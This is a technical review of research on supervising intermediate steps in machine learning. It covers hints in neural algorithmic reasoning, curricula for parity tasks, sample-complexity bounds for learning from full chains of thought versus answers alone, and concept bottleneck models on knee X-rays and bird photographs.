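Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, noticed that the usual comparison puts the network without hints at a disadvantage, because removing the hints also removes the part of the network that computes them and feeds them back. They kept this part but didn't supervise its contents, so that the network could learn its own use for it. They also removed the items' position numbers from tasks whose answer doesn't depend on them, and set the number of steps by the input size instead of copying it from an algorithm.

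The redesigned network beat the standard network with hints on 14 of 18 tasks. This count slightly overstates its advantage, because four of the tasks (insertion sort, bubble sort, quicksort and heapsort) differ only in their hints. Without hints they are one task, so a single sorting score counts as four wins. Counting sorting once gives 11 wins out of 15.

Bevilacqua and colleagues had published a different solution a few months earlier, in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* (2023). They kept the hints but stopped using them as targets. Many inputs lead an algorithm to the same next step. For example, bubble sort begins on both [2, 1, 3] and [2, 1, 5, 3] by comparing 2 with 1 and swapping them. Bevilacqua and colleagues used the hints to construct such pairs, and trained the network to represent the relevant part of both inputs the same way.

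The table compares the methods on selected tasks. Scores are micro-F1, a measure of accuracy, on the larger test inputs, with standard errors of up to 8 points.

| Task | Hints as targets | No hints, usual network | No hints, redesigned | Hints used to pair inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 32.1 | 68.5 | 90.7 | 95.2 |
| Insertion sort | 75.3 | 77.3 | 90.7 | 92.7 |
| Strongly connected components | 38.5 | 57.6 | 66.4 | 76.8 |
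| Shortest paths (Dijkstra) | 93.4 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Shortest paths between all pairs (Floyd–Warshall) | 46.5 | 40.8 | 42.2 | 72.2 |
| Binary search | 74.6 | 93.2 | 85.3 | 89.7 |

Pairing inputs gives the best score on most graph problems. For sorting, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova did even better by pairing inputs without any hints. Any comparison-based sorting method goes through the same steps on two arrays whose items are in the same relative order, so they trained the network to treat such arrays alike, and the score rose from 90.7 to 98.7. In both methods, the improvement came from training the network to ignore certain differences between inputs. This constrains the network less than prescribing its state at every step, and it worked better in these experiments.

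The strongest recent results also favour training without hints. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) reports a mean score of 96.64% across all 30 tasks with a network that stores information about pairs of elements instead of single ones. Removing hints improved results on most tasks, and the networks without them generally did better on inputs of up to 256 elements. Hints still helped on six tasks, including depth-first search. The networks with hints were shallower, so depth may explain part of the difference.

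Hints still seem necessary in one setting, where the network is restricted to a small number of discrete states. This restriction, used in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024), makes it possible to show that a learned rule will work on graphs of any size. Without hints, these networks never reached a perfect validation score, even on breadth-first search, one of the easiest tasks in the benchmark.

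### Why a prescribed route can hurt

Insertion sort puts one item into place at a time, which suits a processor that does one thing at a time. A graph network updates every item at once, and could compare each with all the others in a single step. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova looked at the intermediate predictions and found that the network without hints had reached almost all of its final outputs within the first few steps. Hints made the network learn a slower method, in which its predictions changed more gradually and partly followed the order of the algorithm.

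It didn't learn that method very well either. The order indicated by its hint predictions often differed from its final answer, which suggests that it treated the hints as a separate task. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) likewise finds that the standard network fits the hints for insertion sort only weakly, and can often produce the sorted list before the algorithm would have finished. Training a network on intermediate steps therefore doesn't guarantee that its answer depends on them.

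A network can also fit the hints perfectly and still learn the wrong rule. Breadth-first search explores a graph outwards from a starting node, one link further at each step, and the hint is the set of nodes reached so far. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, trained 23 networks that differed only in their random seed on 6,000 small graphs. Six reproduced every hint in the training data. On large graphs that were both deep and densely connected, these six got some steps right, then began marking nodes as reached too early.

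In 99% of the training graphs, the search finished within five steps, so the hints gave almost no information about how the network should behave later. An input giving each node's number of neighbours, which was unusually high in the dense graphs, triggered the failure. Adding 200 dense graphs to the training data, an increase of about 3%, removed every failure. Leaving out the neighbour count, which breadth-first search doesn't need, also removed every failure.

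Hints are therefore most useful when the answer alone gives gradient descent no useful signal, as with parity, and when the network can easily perform each step. They do harm when the answer already provides enough signal and the algorithm is a poor fit for the network. Depth-first search may fall in between. Its answer depends on a long sequence of choices that are hard to make in parallel, which would explain why Yu and colleagues still found hints useful there.

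### Short tasks before long ones

A curriculum, which orders the training data from easy to hard, can replace step labels altogether for parity. If all the bits after a certain point are zero, the answer for the whole input equals the running parity up to that point. In the example above, the input 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 has the answer 0, which is the second entry in the last column of the table. A learner that starts with such inputs and gradually moves to inputs with more ones gets the same labels as before, each as the final answer for an easier input.

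A curriculum replaces the work of labelling steps with the work of choosing inputs. If the learner could choose any input, it could query the d inputs that contain a single 1 and learn one hidden bit from each. A curriculum is less attractive when the inputs are recordings that can't be shortened, or when a short version of the problem is as hard to label as a step.

*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trains a language model with a curriculum of this kind. In phase k, the model learns the parity of the first k bits, and it can store intermediate results in extra unlabelled tokens. In the next phase, it only has to combine the latest stored result with one more bit. On parities of hidden subsets, this curriculum worked much better than one that ordered the data but gave the model no extra tokens. Abbe and colleagues found that extra unlabelled tokens don't help when the model faces the full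 problem from the start, but here the model learns what to write in them from the shorter problems.

A developer who has worked solutions can train a model by revealing most of a solution and having the model complete it, then revealing less and less. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) analyses this method on a chain of parities, where revealing one bit turns a three-bit parity into a two-bit one. Under a conjecture about ordinary networks, learning the parity of k bits out of d takes at least on the order of d^(k−1) training steps. With d = 100, this lower bound is 10,000 steps for three-bit parities and 100 for two-bit ones, up to a constant factor.

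A model trained on an easier task can sometimes solve a harder one without further training. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) trains a one-layer Transformer on the "even pairs" problem, which is equivalent to checking whether a string's first and last symbols match. The trained model can then solve parity when it is applied repeatedly to its own outputs.

Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, calculate how much supervision a curriculum can save. They consider computations that apply one unknown rule T times, where each state contains everything needed for the next step. Labelling every state of even a single example takes T labels. Their learner instead picks shorter stretches of the computation, obtains the state at the end of each, and combines what it has learned to handle longer ones. It needs 2^Õ(√log T) labels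 in total, which grows more slowly than any positive power of T.

They also consider a model that gets no state labels, only a check of its final answers. Suppose it solves a 10-step problem half the time. If its failures are independent, it solves a 100-step problem about once in a thousand attempts, so it has almost no successes to learn from. With the curriculum, the model only needs a reasonable initial success rate on the short problems. Both results assume that the rule is deterministic and the same at every step, and that the learner can get an answer, or a check of one, for any short problem it chooses.

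## Proofs about learning from full chains of thought

A curriculum only works if the learner can start with short problems. Many developers have only full-length problems with recorded solutions, and must choose whether to train on the whole solutions or just the final answers. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, bounded the number of examples a learner needs in each case, and several papers later tightened those bounds.

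### One rule applied many times

In this model, an unknown rule reads a string of symbols and produces the next symbol. It then reads the string with that symbol added, produces another, and so on for T steps. The last symbol is the answer, and all T symbols together are the chain of thought. A language model produces text in the same way, using the same parameters for every token.

Suppose the hidden rule is to append 1 if the last two bits differ and 0 if they match. Starting from 01, four steps give 1, 0, 1, 1. With outcome supervision, the learner sees only that 01 leads to a final 1. A full chain gives it four examples of the rule: 01 is followed by 1, 011 by 0, 0110 by 1, and 01101 by 1. In both cases, the learner is tested on predicting the last symbol for new inputs.

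Let d be the VC dimension of the class of rules that the learner considers possible. Joshi and colleagues proved that the following numbers of examples are enough, up to a constant factor:

answers only: (d T log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

full chains: (d log T log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

The number of examples grows at most in proportion to T with answers alone and to the logarithm of T with full chains.

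Both proofs count the different ways in which the candidate rules can behave on the training data. Sauer's lemma, a standard result, limits this number. On N strings, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eN/d)^d patterns of outputs, which for large N is far fewer than the 2^N conceivable ones. A set of m chains contains mT places where a rule has to produce a symbol, so N = mT. If the candidate rules can get m chains right or wrong in every combination, then

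2^m ≤ (e m T / d)^d.

For d = 100 and T = 1,000, the largest m that satisfies this is about 1,500, which is an upper bound on the VC dimension of the task of predicting whole chains.

When the training data contain only inputs and answers, they don't show which strings a candidate rule should produce in between. Each input has up to 2^T possibilities. Substituting N = m × 2^T into the same inequality raises the limit to about 101,000.

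Joshi and colleagues found classes that do need as many examples as counting every possible continuation suggests. In one such class, each rule has a table of dT hidden bits, arranged in d groups of T. The input names one bit. The rule writes out that bit's group in order, except for the last bit, and then gives the named bit as its answer. With d = 100 and T = 1,000, the table has 100,000 bits. An answer reveals one of them, while a chain reveals almost a whole group. If the input is equally likely to name any bit, a learner needs about 390,000 answers or 390 chains to bring its expected error down to 1%.

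The rule always writes 0 after a partial chain that contains a wrong bit, so its outputs on two strings from the same group can't take all four combinations. The VC dimension of the rule is therefore still only 100.

The saving also depends on the rule being the same at every step. In an earlier model by Malach, each step has its own rule, so a learner has T rules to learn. Joshi and colleagues point out that the number of examples must then grow in proportion to T, even with full chains. The modules of a self-driving system are more like Malach's model, since finding vehicles and choosing a path are different functions.

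### Longer chains don't need more examples

A factor of log T is small (about 10 for a chain of 1,000 symbols), but it left open whether longer chains need more examples. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) proved that for any class of finite VC dimension, the number of full chains a learner needs has an upper limit that doesn't depend on T.

Their proof uses sample compression. Suppose a learner can pick out a few training examples and reconstruct from them a predictor that gets all the other examples right. The other examples then serve as a test that a bad predictor would be unlikely to pass by luck. Hanneke and colleagues split every chain into T separate examples of the rule, as with 01 above. They train several predictors, each on steps from a small number of chains, and combine them by majority vote. To reconstruct the vote, the learner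 needs to keep only those few chains, and their number doesn't grow with T.

The resulting limit is roughly proportional to d times the dual VC dimension, a related measure in which rules and inputs swap roles. The dual dimension can be as large as 2^(d+1), which for d = 100 would be far worse than a factor of log T for any chain of practical length. However, it is often about the same size as d. For rules that compare a weighted sum of the last d bits with a threshold, Hanneke and colleagues reached the best possible rate of (d + log 1/δ)/ε.

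*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) then proved this rate for every class with binary symbols. This is also the rate for learning to predict a single symbol. Li had achieved it shortly before, but with a method that builds an enormous graph for every new input. Bagging is much simpler. It trains several predictors on random resamples of the chains and chooses each symbol by a vote among their predictions.

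With voting, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on T, because only most of the predictors have to be right at any given step, and different ones can be wrong at different steps. A single predictor has to be right at every step, and for some classes, one that fits all of its training chains still needs log T times as many examples. Longer chains do need more computation with voting. With δ = 5%, the method uses 16 predictors for chains of 1,000 symbols and 26 for chains of a million.

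*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proves a similar result for learners that receive their examples one at a time. The result requires the class to have finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition than finite VC dimension. The cut-off rules used earlier to illustrate VC dimension 1, for instance, have infinite Littlestone dimension.

### With answers alone, length may or may not matter

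Hanneke and colleagues also showed that, with answers alone, nearly any rate of growth between constant and linear occurs for some class of rules. The only conditions are that the rate never decreases and that its value for T₁ + T₂ steps is at most the sum of its values for T₁ and T₂.

The construction of such classes starts with rules that each have an infinite hidden sequence of bits. If the input is the beginning of that sequence, the rule writes the next bit, and otherwise it writes 0. Suppose the sequence starts with T zeros. Running the rule for T steps on each of the inputs 0, 00, 000 and so on, up to T zeros, gives bits T + 1 to 2T of the sequence as the final answers. Those T bits can be anything, so all of them must be learned, even though the class of these rules has VC dimension 1.

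Slower growth comes from restricting where the sequence may contain a 1. For growth like √T, the allowed positions are 1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, or the same pattern shifted along the sequence. No stretch of 100 positions contains more than 10 of them, so a 100-step problem has at most 10 unknown bits instead of 100.

Hanneke and colleagues proved that no number like the VC dimension both identifies the classes with slower-than-linear growth and bounds their growth rate.

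The answer is simple for a finite class. Every candidate rule gives exactly one answer to each input, however many steps it takes, so for a class of |F| rules,

2 (log |F| + log 1/δ) / ε

answers are enough for any T. Computers store each parameter in a fixed number of bits, so every network of a given size belongs to a finite class, and growth has to stop somewhere. The ceiling can be too high to matter. For the network of 10.6 million parameters in the addition experiments, at 16 bits per parameter, it is about 24 billion examples at ε = 1%.

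### Counting symbols instead of examples

With d = 100, T = 1,000 and ε = 1%, a class with linear growth needs dT/ε = 10 million answers or d/ε = 10,000 full chains, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Chains therefore reduce the number of examples by a factor of 1,000. But each chain contains 1,000 symbols, so the total is 10 million symbols either way.

For classes with slower growth, chains save fewer examples and reveal more symbols than the answers do:

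| Growth with answers alone | Answers needed | Chains needed | Symbols in the chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to T | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Proportional to √T | 316,000 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Proportional to log T | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |

The price of a chain determines in which rows of the table chains save money. Chains cost almost nothing extra if a program logs its own steps, or if people have to write out the solution anyway to find the answer, so the developer keeps the full saving in examples. If a chain costs 50 times as much as an answer, using chains costs a twentieth as much overall with linear growth, but about 1.6 times as much with growth like √T. If annotators charge by the symbol, chains at best break even in this table.

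These figures come from worst-case bounds, in which chains reduce the factor dT to d but do not change the factor 1/ε. In some tasks, chains also reduce the 1/ε factor.

### How quickly a chain exposes a wrong rule

A rule that is wrong on 1% of inputs takes about a hundred answers to expose, but if its chain is wrong on half of the inputs, one or two chains are usually enough. Altabaa and colleagues turned this observation into a formula in *CoT Information*. For the correct rule h* and a rival h, they define

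I(h*, h) = −log P[h and h* give the same chain and the same answer],

where P is the probability over random inputs. The chain-of-thought information of the whole class, I(ε), is the smallest value of I(h*, h) among all rivals that give the wrong answer on more than a fraction ε of inputs. For a finite class H, the number of chains that suffices is

(log |H| + log 1/δ) / I(ε).

In the proof, a rival with information I fits one random example with probability e^(−I), and m independent examples with probability e^(−mI). With this many examples, the probability that any bad rival fits them all is at most δ.

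Suppose there are a million candidate rules, with δ = 5% and ε = 1%. If chains add no information beyond the answers, I(ε) is about 0.01, and the formula gives about 1,700 examples. If every bad rule produces a different chain from the correct rule on at least half of the inputs, I(ε) is at least 0.69, and 25 examples are enough.

I(ε) is never smaller than ε, because two rules with different answers can be told apart by those answers alone. It is close to ε for the faulty adder described earlier, whose carries and sums go wrong on the same inputs. Since the formula uses the smallest value among the rivals, one such rival is enough to remove the guaranteed saving. A better learning method can't avoid this, because with fewer than log(1/δ)/I(ε) examples, some bad rival fits all of them with probability at least δ.

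Altabaa and colleagues tested the formula on finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and move between a few states. The answer is whether the machine finishes in a particular state, and the chain lists the states it visits. For strings of 10 symbols, the formula predicted that a learner would need about 600 times fewer examples to get every answer right if the examples included chains. In simulations with 500 trials per sample size, the learner needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer. Each of these chains contains 10 states, so using 600 times fewer examples still means using 60 times fewer labels.

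The predicted saving increased with the length of the string, because a longer path goes through more of the machine's transitions. The early part of each path provided most of the information, so a developer could probably leave the later states unlabelled without losing much information.

Chains helped much less in a second simulation, where the rule computes a weighted sum of the last 8 bits and writes 1 if the sum is at least zero. With chains of 16 symbols, the formula predicted that learning from chains would take about a sixth as many examples as learning from answers alone, and in the simulation it took about a fifth. Since each chain has 16 symbols, that still meant supervising roughly three times as many symbols.

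In both simulations, the learner listed all the candidate rules that fit the data and picked one at random. This was possible because the classes were small. The weighted sums, for instance, used only the weights −1, 0 and 1, which gives 6,561 rules.

### Finding the rule

Listing every rule is impossible for large classes, and Joshi and colleagues suggest that the biggest advantage of chains is that they make the search for a rule feasible. They studied the same kind of threshold rule, but allowed any real numbers as weights. Each step in a full chain gives one linear inequality that the weights must satisfy. Linear programming, a standard method for solving such inequalities, finds suitable weights in polynomial time.

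With answers alone, the learner can't write down these inequalities, because it doesn't know the intermediate bits. Joshi and colleagues proved that if certain circuits made of threshold gates are hard to learn, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the rules from answers, even with an error rate only slightly better than guessing. The hardness of those circuits would follow from the security of RSA encryption. A single threshold rule, applied repeatedly, can compute the gates of such a circuit one after another, so a fast learner for the rules would also be a fast learner for the circuits.

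The answers contain the necessary information. There are only about 2^(d²) different threshold rules on d bits, up to a constant in the exponent, so learning requires at most on the order of d²/ε answers. With d = 100 and ε = 1%, this is about a million answers, compared with 10,000 chains. Collecting a hundred times as much data might be feasible, but running an exponential-time search wouldn't be.

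The contrast is even clearer for general computer programs. Joshi and colleagues represent a program as a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table. For each internal state and each symbol it might read, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A machine with 100 states has a table of 300 entries, each with 600 possible values.

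By the formula for finite classes, about 384,000 examples are enough for an error of 1% with 95% confidence. The number is the same whether the learner sees full chains or only answers, and it doesn't depend on how long the program runs. It stays low in this case because the program reuses one table at every step. Chains keep the computation manageable, because every step reveals an entry of the table, which the learner copies. With answers alone, the obvious method is to search through 600^300 possible tables.

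### When the route is harder than the answer

In all of these results, the learner can ignore the chain if it isn't useful. Requiring the trained system to produce the correct chain is stricter, and meeting that requirement can take more data than learning the answer.

Joshi and colleagues give a two-step example with D special inputs, each of which has its own hidden bit. The rule writes the hidden bit in the first step and 0 in the second, so the answer is always 0 and a learner needs no data to predict it. To predict the first step, the learner has to learn D unrelated bits. For any learner given fewer than D/2 examples, there is some set of hidden bits and some distribution of inputs that give it at least a one-in-seven chance of getting a quarter or more of the first steps wrong. If D is 10,000, a developer needs at least 5,000 examples to rule this out, even though predicting the answer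 alone requires none.

Written solutions could have a similar structure. Suppose each solution began with the number of the textbook page that contains the relevant formula. A model would have to memorise the page numbers to reproduce the solutions, even if it could calculate the answers without them.

Hanneke and colleagues proved that if the VC dimension of the rules is infinite, no number of examples is enough to learn the full chains, although the answers may still be easy to learn. In one class they constructed, the answer is known without data after any even number of steps but can't be learned, even from full chains, after any odd number.

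Trying to fit the chains can also keep a learner from finding a rule that gives the right answers. Altabaa and colleagues describe a class that contains a rule with perfect answers but no rule that ever reproduces the training chains. If a learner counts an example as wrong whenever the chain or the answer is wrong, every rule fails on every example, so the learner can't distinguish the rule with perfect answers from the others. If it ignored the chains, it would have the usual guarantee for learning from answers. The hints for insertion sort in CLRS may be a less extreme case, since the standard network fits them poorly but can often sort the list anyway.

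To cover such cases, Altabaa and colleagues define a second version of their measure. They take every rule whose answer error is at least ε above the lowest possible, and find how far its chain error is above that of the rule that fits the chains best. The smallest of these gaps is the new measure. The number of examples needed grows with one over its square. Unlike I(ε), it can be smaller than ε, and it is zero in the example above.

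### Imperfect chains and multiple sources

Most of these theorems assume that a single rule in the class produced every training chain without error. Real data sets would rarely meet this condition. In 10,000 chains of 1,000 symbols, an error rate of one symbol in a million leaves about ten wrong symbols. It may then be that no rule in the class fits all the data, in which case a learner that looks for a perfect fit would not find one.

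Language models usually choose their tokens at random, according to probabilities they compute. In *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) study rules that assign a probability to the next bit. The learner has to estimate the probability that the last bit is 1. A full chain is less informative here than in the deterministic model, because it shows only the bit drawn at each step and not its probability.

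Even so, chains can save more examples than before. If the two kinds of learner have to reach exactly the same accuracy, the ratio between the number of answers and the number of chains has no general upper limit. Doron-Arad and colleagues do find a limit when the learner with chains has to be more accurate by a constant factor. The number of answers is then at most on the order of T/ε times the number of chains, and for some classes it is really that large. For T = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the ratio is 100,000. (Here ε measures the discrepancy between the true and estimated probabilities, so it isn't directly comparable with an error rate.)

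They also examine a more natural class, logistic rules, which convert a weighted sum of the last d bits into a probability. When T = d², the learner needs on the order of d/ε chains or d²/ε answers, apart from logarithmic factors. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 10,000 chains or a million answers. But each chain has 10,000 symbols, so the chains contain 100 million in total, a hundred times as many as the answers. Chains still have a computational advantage, since a polynomial-time algorithm can learn the rules from them, but none can learn them from answers if noisy parities are hard to learn.

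The assumption that each problem has one correct chain is harder to relax. It is reasonable for a program's log, but a theorem can have several valid proofs, and a learner that must match one of them would be penalised for finding another. Hanneke and colleagues note that a more realistic theory would have to allow for several correct outputs.

Solutions written by different people also take different routes to the same answer. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* proves that mixing these routes can make learning computationally hard. In that paper's experiments on parities, however, Transformers still learned when the order of the steps varied between examples, and the number of examples they needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of hidden bits.

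None of these theoretical models includes pretraining. A pretrained language model can already carry out many steps, so it may need far fewer examples of either kind than a learner that starts with nothing. The bounds don't show whether pretraining would increase or reduce the advantage of chains.

Developers may also have both kinds of data, such as answer keys for many problems and worked solutions for a few. Joshi and colleagues leave open how many full chains a learner needs to make learning computationally feasible when it also has unlimited answers.

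## Concept labels for knee X-rays and bird photographs

The theorems about chains of thought assume the steps are already recorded, but for images someone usually has to produce them. A radiologist grading a knee X-ray for arthritis looks at bone spurs and the space between the bones, yet a data set may record only the grade. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) measured what a network gains when the data also include these intermediate judgments.

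### From image to concepts to answer

A concept bottleneck model consists of two functions. The first, g, turns an input x, such as an X-ray, into k numbers, one for each named concept. The second, f, turns those numbers into the answer. The prediction is f(g(x)), so it depends on the image only through the k numbers.

Let c be the correct concepts and y the correct answer, and let L_C and L_Y measure the errors on each. Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways:

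independent: g minimises L_C(g(x), c), and f minimises L_Y(f(c), y)

sequential: g minimises L_C(g(x), c), and then f minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y)

joint: g and f together minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)

With independent training, f learns from correct concepts but after training receives g's imperfect predictions. With sequential training, f can learn to allow for g's mistakes. Joint training can also change the predicted concepts if that improves the answer, and the weight λ limits how far they move from the labels. At λ = 0, nothing ties the k numbers to the concepts, and the result is a standard network.

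The X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have knee arthritis or are at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 data points, each showing one knee at one visit, from 4,172 of these people. The answer is the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which measures severity and which Koh and colleagues reduced to four levels, 0 to 3. Ten concepts describe bone spurs, hardened bone and narrowed joint space in different parts of the knee. Radiologists use these features to decide the grade, so the concepts suit the task unusually well.

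The second data set has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The table gives the test results for both data sets. The X-ray error is the root-mean-square error on the 0–3 scale.

| Network | Trained on concept labels | Answer must go through the concepts | X-ray error | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | No | 0.441 | 17.5% |
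| Multitask | Yes | No | 0.425 | 16.2% |
| Joint bottleneck | Yes | Yes | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | Yes | Yes | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | Yes | Yes | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The multitask network predicts both the concepts and the answer from the same hidden layer. It learns from the concept labels, but its answer doesn't depend on its concept predictions. Comparing it with the other networks therefore separates the value of training on concept labels from the value of computing the answer from predicted concepts.

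On X-rays, the labels alone lowered the error from 0.441 to 0.425, about 70% of the improvement that the best bottlenecks achieved. The remaining improvement of 0.007 is within the variation between training runs. On birds, the labels alone lowered the error rate slightly, but forcing the answer through the attributes raised it by roughly 4 to 8 percentage points.

Predicting the answer from concepts also lets a radiologist correct a concept they disagree with, which updates the answer. In a simulation, replacing two predicted concepts with the recorded ones reduced the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bottlenecks also made fewer errors when the birds' backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto one type of background for training, then switched the pairings for the test. The standard network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test photographs, compared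 with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck.

### The X-ray saving, counted in labels

Koh and colleagues also retrained the networks on smaller samples. Trained on about 25% of the X-ray data, the sequential bottleneck did as well as the standard network trained on all of it.

The label count should exclude the 11,320 X-rays reserved for testing. That leaves 21,340 for training and 3,709 for validation, which were used to decide when to stop training. The smaller samples came from both the training and validation sets.

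| | Standard network, all data | Sequential bottleneck, a quarter of the data |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 25,049 | about 6,260 |
| Grades | 25,049 | about 6,260 |
| Concept labels | 0 | about 62,600 |
| All labels | 25,049 | about 68,900 |

The bottleneck needed a quarter as many X-rays but 2.75 times as many labels. Suppose an X-ray with its grade costs A and its ten concept labels cost C. The bottleneck is cheaper if (A + C)/4 is less than A, that is, if C is less than 3A. This is likely if every new X-ray requires a patient visit and the radiologist only has to write down features that the grade already depends on. It is unlikely if the X-rays already exist and each concept takes as long to judge as a grade.

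Some labels took more than one reading. Two radiologists read each X-ray for the grade and for joint-space narrowing, which covers two of the ten concepts, and one radiologist read the other eight. That makes 14 readings per X-ray with concepts and two without, not counting the third reader who settled some disagreements. Labeling the bottleneck's quarter of the X-rays would then take about 87,700 readings, compared with 50,100 for grading all of them.

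The actual number was lower, because the study read those eight concepts only for participants who had arthritis in at least one knee at some visit. The researchers who prepared the data filled in zeros for everyone else. If a quarter of the X-rays had full readings, the two totals would be equal.

Because of the zeros, a spur label above zero also indicates that the participant had arthritis at some point, perhaps in the other knee or at a later visit. Part of the reduction in data needed may therefore come from information about other X-rays' grades.

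The factor of four is also imprecise. Quadrupling the bottleneck's data reduced its error by only 5%, from about 0.44 to 0.418. When extra data help so little, a small improvement in the standard network could greatly change the ratio. Koh and colleagues left the multitask network out of this comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much data the concept labels would save without the bottleneck.

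### When fewer examples also means fewer labels

Koh and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the concepts are noisy linear functions of d input numbers, and the answer is a noisy linear function of the k concepts. The excess error is the error above the lowest possible. For an independent bottleneck and a large training set, they show that

excess error of bottleneck / excess error of standard network ≤ ((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

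where σ_C² and σ_Y² are the variances of the noise in the concepts and in the answer. The standard network has to estimate d coefficients from data that contain both kinds of noise. In the bottleneck, the noise in the answer only affects the k coefficients that connect the concepts to it.

Excess error in linear regression falls in proportion to one over the number of examples, so the ratio also applies to the examples needed. But each example now has k + 1 labels instead of one. With d = 1,000 and k = 10:

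| Noise in the concepts | Examples needed, relative to standard | Labels needed, relative to standard |
|---|---|---|
| Same variance as in the answer | 0.51 | 5.6 |
| One ninth of the variance in the answer | 0.11 | 1.2 |
| None | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The bottleneck always needs fewer examples here, but it needs fewer labels only when the concepts are almost free of noise.

### Why the bird labels saved so little

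The bird data set originally had 312 attributes, which a crowdworker with no bird expertise judged for each photograph, making about 3.7 million judgments in total. The workers often disagreed, for example about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. The researchers kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species shared.

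After the vote, a table of 200 species × 112 attributes = 22,400 entries describes the whole data set. A field guide could supply most of it without anyone labelling a photograph. Once the table exists, a photograph's species label determines all 112 of its attributes, so labelling them separately adds no information. Labelling the spurs on a knee X-ray can add information beyond the grade, because two knees with the same grade can have different spurs.

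The table can still help a network apply what it learns about one species to others, for instance by recognising black wings on all kinds of birds. This may be why the joint bottleneck was slightly more accurate than the standard network on small samples, an advantage that disappeared with more data.

The attributes contain enough information to identify the species. In *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, Opsahl and Antun (2024) gave the correct attributes to a simple classifier, and it identified every species. The difficulty is predicting the attributes from the photograph. The sequential and independent bottlenecks got only 3.4% of attributes wrong, but with 112 attributes, that is an average of nearly four mistakes per bird.

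### Letting the answer bypass the concepts

To save data, Opsahl and Antun dropped the requirement that the answer be computed only from the concepts. Their hybrid networks predict the concepts but also have a skip connection, which carries other information from the image directly to the answer. They tested these networks on small sets of bird photographs and on computer-generated pictures of shapes, with 50 to 250 pictures per class.

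The hybrids were generally more accurate than both the ordinary bottleneck and a network without concepts, especially with little data. Like the multitask result, this suggests that concept labels help accuracy most when the network can also use other information. *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, proving that a bottleneck with labels for only some of its concepts can generalise better than one with labels for all of them.

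On birds, however, none of Opsahl and Antun's concept-based networks learned the attributes properly. They got 15 or more attributes wrong on about half of the photographs, which is roughly what guessing would achieve. Koh and colleagues got much better results, probably because they also trained the part of the network that processes the image, while Opsahl and Antun kept it fixed. So the hybrids' higher accuracy on birds isn't evidence that they recognised species by their attributes.

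### Labelling only some of the images

Another way to reduce the cost is to collect concept labels for a fraction of the images and only the final answer for the rest. The 2026 version of *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, by Huang, Lai and Yue, tests this on the bird photographs with three networks. The first is a plain bottleneck. The second represents each concept by a list of numbers, called a concept embedding, instead of a single number. The third is a plain bottleneck with an extra training term that encourages hidden units to form groups with similar activity. The table gives the share of species identified correctly, from one training run each.

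| Network | All concept labels | 20% of labels | 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 65.3% | 24.1% | 10.4% |
| Concept embeddings | 68.8% | 60.7% | 59.4% |
| Bottleneck with grouped units | 68.7% | 63.7% | 63.5% |

The plain bottleneck fails because its answer depends entirely on concepts it has hardly learned. Concept embeddings avoid this, but perhaps partly by passing along information other than the concepts. When Huang and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts with correct ones, accuracy rose less with embeddings than with the plain bottleneck.

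In *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Hu, Huang and colleagues gave each unlabelled image a weighted average of the concept labels of the most similar labelled images. Their network identified 66.7% of birds with concept labels for one photograph per species, and 70.1% with 20% of the labels. A network that used concept embeddings and was trained with all the labels identified 79.8%.

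Bird photographs are an easy test of partial labelling. If the labels come from the per-species table, one labelled photograph per species contains every entry for that species, and a program could copy them to the species' other photographs. Labels can't be copied between medical images in this way.

*Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested partial labelling on medical images. One data set has 671 ultrasound scans of the placenta, with 45 concepts and three levels of severity for a dangerous pregnancy complication. Another has 3,205 skin images with 22 concepts. All networks were trained with the diagnosis for every training image.

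| Concept labels used | Correct diagnoses, placenta | Correct diagnoses, skin |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.3% | 72.3% |
| 10% | 76.9% | 74.0% |
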